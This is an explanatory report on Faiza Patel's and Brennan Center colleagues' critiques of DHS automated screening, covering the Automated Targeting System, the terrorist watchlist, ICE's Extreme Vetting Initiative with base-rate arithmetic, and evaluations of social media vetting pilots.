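# Faiza Patel on AI and Automated Tools in Homeland Security Screening and Vetting

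## Faiza Patel and the DHS systems that score and watchlist travelers

Faiza Patel is a senior director at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law, and heads the center's Liberty and National Security Program. She is also on the board of editors of Just Security, a national security law website. Her background is in international law. According to her Just Security profile, *Faiza Patel*, she clerked at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and held a senior policy post at the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

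Since 2017 Patel has written about how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) checks travelers and immigrants. She argues that DHS relies on software, watchlists and social media searches that it has never shown to work, and that people it flags by mistake have little protection. She has made this case in long reports with colleagues and in testimony to Congress. In *Written Testimony of Faiza Patel*, Patel (2021) told a Senate committee that the department's intelligence office could draw on airline passenger data, immigration files and motor vehicle records as long as its staff reasonably believed that this served one of its broadly worded missions.

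Congress created DHS from 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and four of its current agencies matter most to travelers and immigrants. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decides who may enter the country. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs airport security and decides who boards normally, who gets a closer search and who does not fly. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) investigates, detains and deports people, including those who overstay their visas. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) rules on applications for residence, asylum and citizenship. All four use results from CBP's Automated Targeting System (ATS), which combines dozens of databases and compares travelers with them. The State Department also uses these results. It issues visas but sends the applications to DHS for vetting.

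### Reading a secret system from its paperwork

DHS does not publish the patterns that ATS looks for, or how often it flags the wrong person. In *Social Media Monitoring* (2019, updated March 2020), Patel, Rachel Levinson-Waldman, Sophia DenUyl and Raya Koreh tried to work out how this and related systems operate. They drew on press reports, contracts, departmental handbooks, documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and two kinds of notice that DHS publishes. A system of records notice announces a database in which officials can look up a person by name or number. A privacy impact assessment describes what a system collects, who sees it and how long DHS keeps it.

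This is good evidence for some things, including data flows, retention periods, legal exemptions and purchases. If a DHS notice lists a database among those that ATS copies, there is little room to dispute the data flow. The purchases include roughly $3.2 million in contracts that CBP had awarded since 2015 to Babel Street, a company that sells social media analysis.

However, error rates cannot be calculated from paperwork such as privacy notices, which don't include how many flagged travelers were harmless or how many dangerous ones passed unnoticed. The notices also don't specify how much weight a given post or trip carries, and on such points the report uses words like "likely" and "appears". Practice can also differ from written rules. In 2018 the DHS inspector general found that officers searching phones at the border often left network connections on and failed to delete travelers'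 data from thumb drives, both of which violated CBP procedures. For evidence of performance, Patel and her co-authors relied mainly on DHS's social media pilot programs and on studies of language software, which a later section covers.

### One visitor's route through ATS

A French tourist visiting New York for a week needs no visa, because France belongs to the Visa Waiver Program, but she must fill in an online travel application. In December 2016 CBP added an optional question to it asking for social media identifiers, the usernames that let officials find a person's accounts. Patel and colleagues found that officers could look for an applicant's accounts even if she left the question blank, and could also examine posts by people who had interacted with her on social media.

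CBP copies the application into ATS, where it joins airline reservations, border crossing records, visa files and data from devices that officers have searched. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), the software then compares her details with watchlists, outstanding warrants and other enforcement records, and with "rules", which are patterns that CBP has decided deserve a closer look. CBP bases the rules on officers' experience, past cases, raw intelligence and trends in suspicious activity.

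DHS keeps the rules secret, but Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez (2023), in *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction*, offer a plausible example. If intelligence suggested that people who had spent time in a certain region were more likely to commit a terrorist act, CBP could write a rule that searches visa forms, arrival records and notes of earlier interviews for signs of travel there. A tourist who had visited the region could match the rule without being on any list or suspected of anything.

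If she does match, CBP officers review the match, may look through further records, and can tell their colleagues at the airport to question her. The result is a risk assessment, a judgment made partly by software about how likely she is to pose a threat or break a rule. As DHS described the system in 2017, ATS scores cargo and vehicles but not people, so the common term "risk score" is wrong for travelers. Two practices come close to scoring travelers. TSA's Secure Flight program, which checks about two million passenger records a day, gives each record a percentage, but the percentage expresses confidence that the passenger is the person on a watchlist. ATS also ranks suspected visa overstayers by "associated risk patterns" and sends the ranked list to ICE. The distinction between scores and rule matches matters for audits because a score can be checked against outcomes at different thresholds,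 while an auditor of yes-or-no rule matches would need to test the rules one by one.

Before her flight, Secure Flight also receives a list that ATS compiles using scenarios written by TSA. She may face a closer search or be unable to board. When she lands, CBP may send her to secondary inspection, where officers can question her at length, search her luggage and ask for her phone's passcode. Officers must still admit an American who refuses to give the passcode, though they may keep the phone, but they can send a foreign visitor like her home. CBP promises in its documents that it will not refuse anyone entry solely because of social media. Patel and colleagues consider this promise weak because an officer can pair a doubtful post with almost any other fact. If officers copy her phone, the data goes into ATS, where it can affect later assessments of her or other people.

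The application itself is supposed to be kept for no more than three years. ATS keeps most of its information for fifteen, and DHS admits that it does not "consistently follow source system retention periods", so a record can stay in use for another twelve years after the original database has deleted it. In April 2015 DHS also began copying data in bulk from ATS into a department-wide analysis system. This interim measure was meant to last 180 days but continued for at least three and a half years.

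DHS has also exempted ATS from the parts of the Privacy Act of 1974 that require records about people to be accurate, relevant, timely and complete. Patel and her co-authors treat this as a reason to distrust the risk assessments. But such exemptions are common in law enforcement and security databases, and they remove a legal duty without showing how much of the data is wrong. Still, combined with the fifteen-year default retention period, the exemption means that errors can harm travelers for years and that travelers have few ways to get them corrected.

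### The watchlist

The most important list that ATS checks is the federal terrorist watchlist, now called the Terrorist Screening Dataset. The FBI manages the center that runs it, and other agencies nominate people to it. Two smaller lists are drawn from it: the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding, and the Selectee List, which marks them for extra screening. Patel's reports criticize the watchlist fairly briefly. Her colleagues Levinson-Waldman and José Guillermo Gutiérrez wrote the Brennan Center's fullest critique, *Overdue Scrutiny*.

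Their first complaint is about the watchlist's size and quality. The screening center accepts almost every nomination it receives. The standard is reasonable suspicion, which a nominator can meet by thinking someone might qualify, even if the nominator thinks the person probably does not. Justice Department audits found errors or inconsistencies in nearly 40 percent of the records examined in 2007 and outdated information in 35 percent two years later. Those figures are old, and no later audit with comparable numbers is public, so they are weak evidence about the list today.

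The watchlist is very large, but public counts do not show steady growth over the past decade, even though Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez describe a list that keeps growing. Some figures count people and others count records, and one person with several aliases has several records. The largest figures are for records, with more than 1.5 million in a leaked 2019 copy of the No Fly List alone and 1.9 million in data exposed online in 2021. Counts of people have changed less, from about one million in 2016 to 1.2 million in 2017 and "more than one million" in the latest official review. The number of Americans stayed between 4,600 and 6,000 throughout.

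The complaint about redress is stronger. A traveler who keeps getting stopped can write to DHS's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, but only Americans on the No Fly List learn their status. Everyone else gets a letter that neither confirms nor denies it. Even those who get an explanation may learn very little. DHS told one man only that he had traveled to a particular country in a particular year. The head of TSA makes the final decision, which the traveler can then challenge only by suing.

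*A Course Correction for Homeland Security* (Patel, Levinson-Waldman and Panduranga, 2022) describes the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford who was arrested at San Francisco's airport in 2005 because her name was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had put her on the list by marking the wrong place on a form. She needed eight years of litigation to establish this, and the court ordered the government to pay most of her lawyers' nearly $4 million in costs. One case cannot show how common such mistakes are, but in this one the government's own review failed to fix a simple error. Courts have not consistently sided with the critics. In 2019 a federal judge in Virginia ruled for a group of American Muslims and found the redress program inadequate, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

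The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, analyzed the leaked 2019 lists and concluded that nearly 100 percent of the records corresponded to Muslim names. More than a tenth of the No Fly records contained the name Muhammad. CAIR's result depends on how it sorted names, and names are an imperfect guide to faith. Many Arab Christians share names with Muslims, and names transliterated from Arabic have many spellings, which multiplies records. *DHS Must Evaluate and Overhaul its Flawed Automated Systems*, a Just Security post presenting the 2023 report, was therefore wrong to describe the lists as consisting almost entirely of "Muslim individuals".

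Still, sorting errors are unlikely to account for a share that close to 100 percent, and counting the name Muhammad takes hardly any judgment. The analysis is good evidence that Muslims bear most of the harm when the list is wrong. It does not establish whether officials picked people because of their religion, since a list aimed mainly at groups such as al-Qaeda would also consist mostly of Muslims even if every entry were justified. The nomination rules are better evidence on that question. They forbid using religion, race or national origin as the sole ground for a nomination, but allow each as one ground among several.

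Official reviewers have since raised some of the same criticisms. The Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which reviewed the watchlist in 2023, and more than a dozen lawmakers echoed the Brennan Center's objections, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, published the results of a multiyear study. PCLOB's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025) notes that Congress and the intelligence agencies credit the list with helping to catch known or suspected terrorists, but that people have trouble contesting their listing because they cannot see the classified information behind it.

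The board also released new figures showing that the government removed about a third of the 268 Americans who were on the watchlist and filed complaints in 2022 and 2023, and that 40 percent of the people whom a first check flags as possible matches turn out to be someone else. The removal rate cannot be applied to the million or so others on the list, because these 268 had run into enough trouble to complain. Some of those removed may also have been properly listed at the time and taken off because of new information. Even so, a third is a lot of removals for a list whose American entries the government says it reviews every year. The 40 percent figure measures matching errors, and it could be just as high if every name on the list belonged there.

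The board recommended more regular reviews of the records. It also proposed telling some Americans on the Selectee List about their status if they have repeatedly been sent for extra screening and file a complaint. It asked the government to consider letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence. It did not recommend measuring whether the watchlist is useful, which Just Security calls a critical omission.

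### The case for ATS

In the 2017 privacy assessment, CBP defends ATS as a "decision support tool" that saves officers from going through every traveler's file by hand. An officer still decides what to do about a match, which addresses the concern that a computer could turn people away at the border. Human review does less to address Patel's objection to the quality of the information officers see, because an officer reviewing a match relies on the same records that produced it.

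Seth Stodder, formerly CBP's director of policy and planning, offered a more ambitious defense. In *Finding Terrorist Needles*, Stodder (2008) argued that critics had misunderstood what the system does. Almost a quarter of a million people a day sought entry through international airports, he wrote, and most of them meant no harm. With that many travelers, officers need some way to choose whom to question. Stodder stressed link analysis, which connects travelers to facts already known. If a passenger's ticket was bought with a credit card that a known terrorist had used, ATS can detect the connection.

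Defenders of the system also had the example of Ra'ed al-Banna, a Jordanian with a valid visa whom ATS flagged for further inspection at Chicago's O'Hare airport in 2003. An officer disliked his answers and sent him home, and eighteen months later he drove a car bomb in Iraq.

Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was one of the critics Stodder had in mind. In his reply, *Seth Stodder's Weak Defense*, Harper pointed out that he had never objected to link analysis. He objected to predictive data mining, the search for patterns that identify unknown terrorists, and Stodder had not defended it. Harper also doubted the al-Banna story. In DHS's account, the officer worried about whether al-Banna would respect the terms of his visa, and nobody had shown that al-Banna was a terrorist in 2003. Stodder's remaining evidence was that CBP kept using and improving ATS, which shows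 that CBP values the system but not that it works.

Harper's distinction is useful because the two methods need separate evidence. Searching for a known suspect's credit card is ordinary detective work done quickly, and its value is easy to see. There is little public evidence that rules and predictive models work. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez reviewed all 14 published DHS reports to Congress on data mining and found 29 cases in which ATS helped officers identify someone they then caught or turned away. Only nine of those rested expressly on a risk assessment. Most of the nine involved drugs or doctored documents, and none demonstrated the predictive modeling.

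DHS was presumably free to choose its best examples, so 29 is few against the tens of millions of screenings that the period probably covered. But the reports were never meant as a full count, as Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez acknowledge, and some successes may be classified. They also quote a former DHS official who said that the passenger rules beat random inspection, "but not always by much". This suggests that the rules have some value and that somebody inside the department had compared them with chance. Patel's charge that DHS has published no empirical evaluation of ATS stands, but the lack of one doesn't show that the system has no effect.

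### Tests and remedies

In *A Course Correction*, Patel, Levinson-Waldman and Harsha Panduranga argue that DHS usually launches a program before looking for proof that it works, if it looks at all. They ask the department to get the proof first. TSA spent $1.5 billion over about eight years on officers trained to spot suspicious behavior in airports, without first validating the idea. In another TSA program, Quiet Skies, air marshals followed passengers whom ATS rules had flagged. Officials reportedly told congressional staff that the program had monitored 5,000 US citizens between March and August 2018 and found none of them suspicious.

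The authors want the secretary of homeland security to order reviews of such programs. New ones would need scientific validation and a defined measure of success before even a pilot could start. The next section discusses the difficulty of validating a predictor of something as rare as terrorism.

Their other proposals concern bias and oversight. DHS's nondiscrimination policy would cover religion, which it now omits, and would restrict the use of national origin more tightly. Officials could consider a protected trait only if the law required it, or if trustworthy information about a specific time and place tied a particular person to a concrete threat. A rule that flagged everyone of a given faith or birthplace would fail that test. DHS would publish a guide to what data it collects on Americans, where the data goes and who can use it. The department's Privacy Office, which now mostly advises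 on how to adopt a technology, would also advise on whether to adopt it. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties would assess new programs before they were approved.

Nearly all of this lies within the secretary's power, which made it practical in 2022, when the Biden administration might have been receptive, but a later secretary can undo it. Patel and her colleagues describe how an earlier safeguard was lost this way. The civil rights office's right to review intelligence reports rested only on internal rules, and the first Trump administration easily pushed it aside. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez rely less on the department's goodwill. They propose an outside investigation of ATS and the watchlist, by PCLOB or by a special commission or inspector general that Congress would create. The investigators would have access to classified material and would issue public reports at the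 end.

Both plans have since lost the institutions they depended on. In *Five Findings From an Analysis*, written during the second Trump administration, the immigrant rights lawyer Paromita Shah states in passing that DHS has gutted its civil rights office. President Trump removed PCLOB's Democratic members within days of its watchlist report, and the board still had only one member in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

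## The Extreme Vetting Initiative and the problem of predicting rare crimes

Critics of ATS have to guess at rules that CBP keeps secret. They knew more about ICE's Extreme Vetting Initiative because ICE publicly described the software it wanted before anyone had built it. The agency posted its objectives on a federal contracting website in June 2017 and held an "industry day" for interested companies the next month. IBM, Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat were among the firms that learned what the government wanted, according to The Intercept's *Trump's "Extreme-Vetting" Software Will Discriminate Against Immigrants "Under a Veneer of Objectivity"*.

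ICE wanted to automate vetting that its staff did largely by hand. The software would judge how likely a visa applicant was to become a "positively contributing member of society", and whether the applicant could contribute to the national interest or intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts after arriving. It would search government databases and public sources such as social media, blogs, academic websites and radio. The contractor would have to generate at least 10,000 investigative leads a year. ICE told vendors that private companies already used this kind of analysis to look for outliers and causes of risk, and it wanted to do the same for national security.

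The software would have replaced a simpler system called PATRIOT. Sharma (2019) explains in *The National Vetting Enterprise* that PATRIOT checks an applicant against government databases and returns a red light if it finds derogatory information and a green light otherwise. An ICE officer reviews the result before a consular officer makes the final decision. The new software would also have given red and green lights, but based on the new criteria.

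Those criteria came almost word for word from President Trump's first travel ban, the order of January 27, 2017 that suspended entry from seven mostly Muslim countries. It directed agencies to develop ways to judge applicants' likely contributions and detect criminal or terrorist intent. The order that replaced it in March kept a version of the test for crime and terrorism but dropped the phrase "positively contributing member of society", which ICE still used in June.

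### The two letters and Patel's article

In November 2017 opponents sent two letters to the acting secretary of homeland security. In one, 54 experts in machine learning and related fields argued that the software could not work. The other, posted by the Brennan Center for Justice (2017), came from 56 civil rights, privacy and immigrant groups, including the center itself. Patel's colleague Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology organized both letters.

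Days later, Patel (2017) made the case against the initiative in *Extreme Vetting by Algorithm*, published in Just Security. Much of her technical argument comes from the experts' letter, which she quotes at length. She argues that no one can measure undefined traits, that software makes too many mistakes when predicting rare events, and that vague criteria would let officials discriminate against Muslims. The next section covers two other warnings from her and the coalition, that ICE would misread posts and that travelers would censor themselves.

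### Undefined traits and discrimination

The coalition letter points out that American law does not define a "positively contributing member of society". The experts expected developers to use proxies, which are easily observed traits that stand in for the one ICE wanted to know about. A developer might measure someone's contribution to society by income, although much useful work pays badly. Or the software might treat a Facebook post criticizing US foreign policy as a sign that the person threatens the national interest.

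Machine learning still requires a definition of a good immigrant. As Sharma described it, the software would have learned by trial and error, with a person confirming whether each red or green light was correct. That person would have to apply some such definition, and the software would learn to reproduce it. David Robinson of the technology and civil rights group Upturn, who signed the experts' letter, told The Intercept that a contractor could "tweak the formula until they like the answers" and then call the result objective.

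Proxies can also appear without anyone choosing them. An Inkstick article pointed out that a model trained to find terrorists might use low income or a particular nationality as a warning sign without its operators knowing.

This is Patel's most durable argument. Language software is far better now than in 2017 and would misread fewer posts, but a more accurate model only matches people's labels more closely. ICE could have met part of the objection by choosing a definition, such as paying taxes and avoiding conviction for five years. Auditors could then have checked the predictions against what people later did, and the debate would have shifted to whether such a forecast is a fair reason to refuse a visa.

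Patel argued that the same vagueness made discrimination possible. Officials who believed that Muslims threaten American values could use "malleable concepts" such as the national interest to keep them out, she wrote. She expected the software to borrow from domestic programs against violent extremism, which already treated Muslims' concerns about US foreign policy as a possible warning sign. The coalition letter also cites Trump's remark in an October 2016 debate that the proposed Muslim ban had "morphed into extreme vetting for certain areas of the world". Patel and colleagues later cited a leaked 2018 DHS draft suggesting that the administration was considering labeling young Muslim men "at-risk persons" who needed intensive screening.

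All this is good evidence of the initiative's origins and of whom its political sponsors had in mind, but weaker evidence of what the software would have done, because ICE never built it and nobody could test whom it flagged. Federal courts had blocked several versions of the travel ban when Patel wrote, but the Supreme Court upheld the third in June 2018.

Vague criteria are also dangerous when people apply them. An officer who has to decide whether someone will contribute to society can discriminate without software, and may be harder to catch than a biased program, because an auditor can run the same records through a program repeatedly and compare the results by religion or nationality. But auditors can do this only if the agency lets them, and the secrecy around ATS makes it doubtful that ICE would have.

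### How often a flag would be right

The statistical argument depends on the base rate, which is how common the predicted trait or behavior is in the whole group. Patel cites a Cato Institute study that found that over forty years the United States issued 7.38 million visas for each one that went to a terrorist. About 15 million people apply for visas each year, so at that rate about two of them would be terrorists.

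Suppose ICE had a tool that was right 99 percent of the time, both about terrorists and about everyone else. Nobody has shown that such a tool exists. It would almost certainly flag both terrorists, but it would also flag 1 percent of the other 15 million people, which is about 150,000 harmless people, or false positives. Only about one flag in 75,000 would be correct.

The general formula is:

Share of flags that are correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

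When very few of the people screened will commit the crime a tool is meant to predict, most of the people it flags will be harmless. A tool that screened 15 million people a year and was right 99.9 percent of the time would still flag 15,000 harmless people. For even half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about two people a year.

Cato's figure is an imperfect base rate because it covers only people who received visas. It leaves out any terrorists whom consular officers turned away, so the rate among applicants could be higher. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, only about one flag in 7,500 would be correct.

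The 99 percent figure is also generous, because developers would have very few cases to learn from. "There are too few examples," Robinson said of immigrants who had attempted terrorism. The coalition cited a 2009 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which called it "unreasonable to aim for predictive models of specific rare events". At two cases a year, ICE would need fifty years to collect a hundred to test its software on. It could train the software on attackers from other countries instead, but it would have to assume that they resembled people applying for US visas. The companies that ICE wanted to imitate rarely have this problem. A bank that predicts loan defaults, for example, sees many of them and soon learns which of its predictions were wrong.

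### Review by officers and more common outcomes

If a red light automatically led to a refusal, ICE would turn away about 75,000 harmless people for every terrorist it stopped. That would be very hard to defend, but ICE does not seem to have wanted refusals without human review. Officers already reviewed PATRIOT's results. Joseph (2017) reported that ICE officials at an industry conference in November 2017 asked for algorithms that would assess the threat from visa holders already in the country, with continued social media surveillance of those deemed high risk.

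Patel's argument is weaker against a tool that only decides whose file an officer reads. The imaginary tool would cut 15 million files to 150,000 and almost certainly keep both terrorists among them. If a false positive led only to a second look at someone's paperwork, many people would accept that to prevent an attack. The objection gets stronger as the consequences grow to a long delay, months of monitoring or a refusal.

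If 180 analysts shared the 150,000 files, each would review about 830 a year and see a terrorist roughly once every 90 years. An analyst who cleared every file would almost never be wrong, so a supervisor would struggle to tell a good analyst from a useless one. Even analysts who were right 99 percent of the time would reject about 1,500 harmless people a year, if their mistakes were independent of the software's.

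The argument weakens again when the outcome is common. Patel and her co-authors give overstay rates for 2017 of 2.06 percent for tourist visas and 4.15 percent for student visas. The same imaginary tool would do much better at predicting overstays:

| Group checked | Number with the outcome | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million visa applicants (terrorism) | 2 | 2 | 150,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
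| 100,000 tourists (overstaying) | 2,060 | 2,039 | 979 | about 2 in 3 |
| 100,000 students (overstaying) | 4,150 | 4,109 | 959 | about 4 in 5 |

If the tool were less accurate, say 80 percent, only about one in seven of the students it flagged would overstay. But ICE could measure that error rate within a few years and decide whether to keep the tool, which it could not do with a tool that predicted terrorism. The same would be true of ICE's score for the risk of absconding, discussed in a later section, if absconding is similarly common.

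Ordinary crime is probably less common than overstaying and more common than terrorism. ICE put crime and terrorism into one criterion, and Patel rejects prediction of both, but her number covers only terrorism. The experts called crime "relatively rare" and terrorism "extremely rare", and that difference greatly affects the arithmetic. Patel also claims that domestic predictive tools "inevitably" disappoint. She supports this with a link to a news story about a Chicago police list of high-risk people that did badly in one evaluation, which is too little evidence for such a sweeping claim.

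### The contract that replaced the software

In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that ICE had given up on the software. The initiative, now called the Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative, would rely on people instead. According to Washington Technology's *ManTech protests General Dynamics win of controversial DHS-ICE contract* (2018), a contractor would supply about 180 people to monitor the social media of 10,000 foreign visitors whom ICE had flagged as high-risk. The monitors would look only at public posts and would stop monitoring any visitor who became a legal resident.

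Opponents took this as agreement. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (2018), Representative Bennie Thompson welcomed that DHS and ICE "agreed with us". Patel and her co-authors wrote that ICE had acknowledged that no software could make the predictions it wanted. Sharma gives a narrower account, in which ICE said it could not find an "out of the box" product of the quality it needed and did not mention the critics' concerns. The outcry may still have influenced the decision, but ICE's stated reason concerned only the products on sale in 2018, so it remained free to try again.

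ICE also kept buying software. Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech 'Extreme Vetting'* (2018) reported that machines would not check the social media of visa holders and applicants. But Patel and colleagues found that the two ICE units the new contract was meant to support both hired Giant Oak, a data mining firm, in August and September 2018 to analyze social media. One unit used a Giant Oak tool to rank people in bulk by "threat level" and watch for changes in their behavior. ICE had stopped trying to measure a person's worth to society, but it still used automated threat assessment.

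The base-rate problem also applies to human monitoring, since someone still has to choose the 10,000 people to monitor. Even if ICE's selection included both of the terrorists expected among a year's applicants, the other 9,998 people under surveillance would not be terrorists.

Accounts of the contract disagree about its date and cost. Patel and her co-authors date the award to June 2018 and say that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that also hears contract disputes, denied the losing bidders' challenges. GAO's *ManTech Advanced Systems International, Inc* (2018) contradicts them on both points. ICE did not ask for bids until June 4, and bidding stayed open until July 11. Sharma dates the award to August, which fits ManTech's protest on August 24.

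GAO upheld part of that protest in November. ICE had marked ManTech down for offering no specific plan to retain staff with security clearances, but had not penalized the winner, SRA International, for the same gap. GAO recommended that ICE reevaluate the bids and make a new decision. SRA's owner, General Dynamics, evidently kept the work, because the trade publication HSToday later named it as the incumbent.

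The $100 million figure in some accounts predates the award. SRA's winning price was $113,051,362 for up to five and a half years, but ICE had signed a blanket purchase agreement, under which an agency pays only for the work it orders. ICE had committed about $15 million by May 2019. HSToday later put spending at about $6 million a year, which would come to $33 million over the full term. HSToday's figure seems to cover only one order, so the total may have been higher, though probably well below $113 million.

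By 2024 the program was smaller and had a more modest purpose. HigherGov's *GS00Q14OADU116-70CMSD24FR0000050*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, records that General Dynamics won a follow-on order that September as the only bidder. The order is worth up to $37.4 million through July 2029, and HigherGov estimates that it pays for about 40 full-time staff. It covers analysis and "visa overstay screening" for an ICE unit that develops national security leads. Of the outcomes in the table above, software has the best chance of predicting overstays, but ICE can often detect them without prediction by matching arrival and departure records.

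ICE had committed $14.8 million to this contract when it issued a stop-work order in February 2026. HigherGov gives no reason for the order. Later that year, ICE was planning an agreement worth more than $100 million for analysts to support screening, vetting and criminal investigations, according to GovCon Wire's *ICE Plans Potential $100M Data Analytics Support BPA for Screening, Vetting Operations*. The announcement does not connect the agreement to the Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative.

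USCIS has also taken up automated vetting. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025) reported that in December 2025 the agency announced a Vetting Center that would use AI and other tools to review pending applications and reopen approved ones, giving priority to people from countries the president had designated as a concern.

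## What government evaluations found about social media screening

DHS tested social media screening on a small scale before ICE asked companies for extreme vetting software. USCIS ran five pilot programs in 2015 and 2016, four on refugees and one on people with fiancé visas who were applying for permanent residence. ICE began a sixth in August 2016 that screened visa applicants from certain countries. At least three of the refugee pilots covered only Syrians or Iraqis, and the software in at least two pilots could translate only from Arabic. Patel bases her case against social media screening largely on what officials wrote about these pilots and on two government decisions from 2021.

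### Results of the pilots

At the end of 2016, DHS summarized the USCIS pilots in a brief for the incoming Trump administration. The agency had screened about 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 applicants for other immigration benefits. According to Patel and colleagues, the agency found social media helpful in "a small number of cases", where it pointed to further lines of inquiry. In three of the four refugee pilots, the accounts showed no "clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even when other checks had already marked the applicant as a potential threat. In the fourth, DHS found no derogatory information about anyone it screened, the Brennan Center (2025) noted in comments written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

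The applicants whom other checks had flagged are the most informative group, because officers should have found something in their accounts if dangerous people revealed themselves online. But some of these applicants may have been harmless, and finding nothing on them would then be correct. Terrorists are also so rare that the 13,500 people probably included none, in which case even a perfect method would have found none.

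The pilots produced better evidence about the staff time screening required. Officials wrote in the brief that social media screening required "labor intensive manual review" and took staff away from the targeted vetting they were trained to do. USCIS had reached a similar view in June 2016, when it reviewed a pilot named after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Officers lacked clear guidance on what counted as derogatory, and could learn more about an applicant from other government records than from social media.

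Patel and her co-authors also point out that USCIS denied none of the 1,500 benefit applications "solely or primarily" because of social media. This is weak evidence that the posts were useless, because agency rules barred officers from denying a benefit solely on that basis.

### Missing measurements and poor results

In February 2017, DHS's inspector general published an audit of all six pilots. The auditors found that DHS had not measured how well the pilots worked and so could not base larger programs on them. That October, DHS's privacy office reviewed the optional social media question on CBP's visa waiver application and found the same problem. CBP had a few success stories but no reliable data. The reviewers recommended tracking measures such as how often information from social media turned out to be wrong.

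Both reviews left open the possibility that screening worked well. Since 2019, the State Department had required visa applicants to list their social media identifiers. But in a 2021 review that Patel attributes to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, officials concluded that the requirement added "no value" to vetting and had "very little impact" on the accuracy of screening.

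This is stronger evidence than the pilots because applicants had named their own accounts, so officers no longer had to search for them. But it covers only what the identifiers added to records the government already held, and officials reached their conclusion before today's language models existed. Someone who thinks the main obstacle was the work of reading posts could reasonably ask for a new test.

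In April 2021 the White House Office of Management and Budget refused to let DHS collect social media identifiers on its own immigration and travel forms. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must show that the information has "practical utility", meaning actual and not just theoretical usefulness. The office concluded that DHS had not shown this, and added that any similar proposal would need benefits that outweighed its "monetary and social" costs. The office was judging DHS's justification, so its refusal is not separate evidence that screening fails.

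Patel sometimes conflates these findings. In the 2019 report, she and her co-authors cite USCIS's "own evaluations" as showing that the pilots were largely ineffective, but later write that the agency "has not evaluated" the effectiveness of its social media programs. In *U.S. AI-Driven “Catch and Revoke” Initiative Threatens First Amendment Rights* (Just Security, March 2025), Patel describes the audit correctly but writes that DHS concluded in the transition brief that monitoring gave no useful information for vetting refugees. She leaves out the few cases in which officials found social media helpful and quotes "no value" without the milder "very little impact".

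Her most careful claim in that article is that the government "has never shown that these efforts are effective". The public record supports this, but not quite the stronger claim that screening cannot work.

One ICE official acknowledged that social media checks had found nobody so far but added that "the day may come when social media will actually find someone" missing from government databases. The pilots suggested that these checks required substantial resources, which weakens the case for continuing them on that possibility alone.

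### Matching accounts and reading posts

Officers in the pilots could not reliably match accounts to applicants. When they found the right account, they struggled to judge "with any level of certainty" whether its contents were authentic and true, or what a post meant in its social context.

The standard example of a misread post dates from 2012, before the pilots, when officers at Los Angeles airport refused entry to a British traveler who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", which was slang for partying. He had also joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe's grave, a reference to a television show. The New York Times attributed this explanation to the travelers, who may not have known everything the officers considered. If it is right, the officers mistook a joke for a threat even though they had the correct account, were reading their own language and could question the author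 in person.

Other signals are ambiguous even to a careful reader. In 2017 the Brennan Center and 34 other groups gave the State Department the example of a Facebook user who "loves" an article about the FBI persuading young Muslims to make statements in support of ISIS. The user might approve of the FBI's actions or be comforting a friend whose family was affected.

### Software that ranks people and reads text

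ICE used a tool from Giant Oak, the data mining firm that two ICE units hired in 2018, for some of this work. ICE used it for national security leads with incomplete addresses and for cases that field agents had failed to resolve. The tool searched for a person's location, contact details and employers. If this was not enough, ICE could ask for a search of the person's friends, relatives and coworkers. The tool also ranked people by threat, and Giant Oak's chief executive said the government could use it to learn when a group was becoming more "prone to violence".

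ICE can check an address by visiting it, but attacks are too rare for the agency to check a threat ranking against what people later do. Under the contract, a Giant Oak social scientist with access to classified information "tweaks the algorithms" to suit the ICE unit and adapts the name matching to certain ethnic groups, alphabets and countries of origin. Better handling of Arabic spellings could prevent mistaken matches, but the contract also suggests which groups ICE expected to search for.

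Patel and her co-authors argued in 2019 that automation made every problem of interpretation worse. They cited studies in which top-rated tools for judging the meaning of text were generally right 70 to 75 percent of the time, and the best about 80 percent. They concluded that software would misinterpret 20 to 30 percent of posts. In another study, researchers correctly predicted Twitter users' political ideology only 27 percent of the time. One tool classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!!" as Danish with 99.9 percent confidence.

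These figures are out of date, and even in 2019 they were a rough guide to how well the tools would work in vetting. Accuracy varies with the task, so a tool's score on one set of texts does not show how many visa applicants' posts it would misread. How bad 27 percent is depends on the number of categories, since random guessing is right half the time with two categories and about 14 percent of the time with seven. The dialect error matters because mistakes like it mainly affect the Black and Hispanic users who write this way, and an average accuracy figure hides them.

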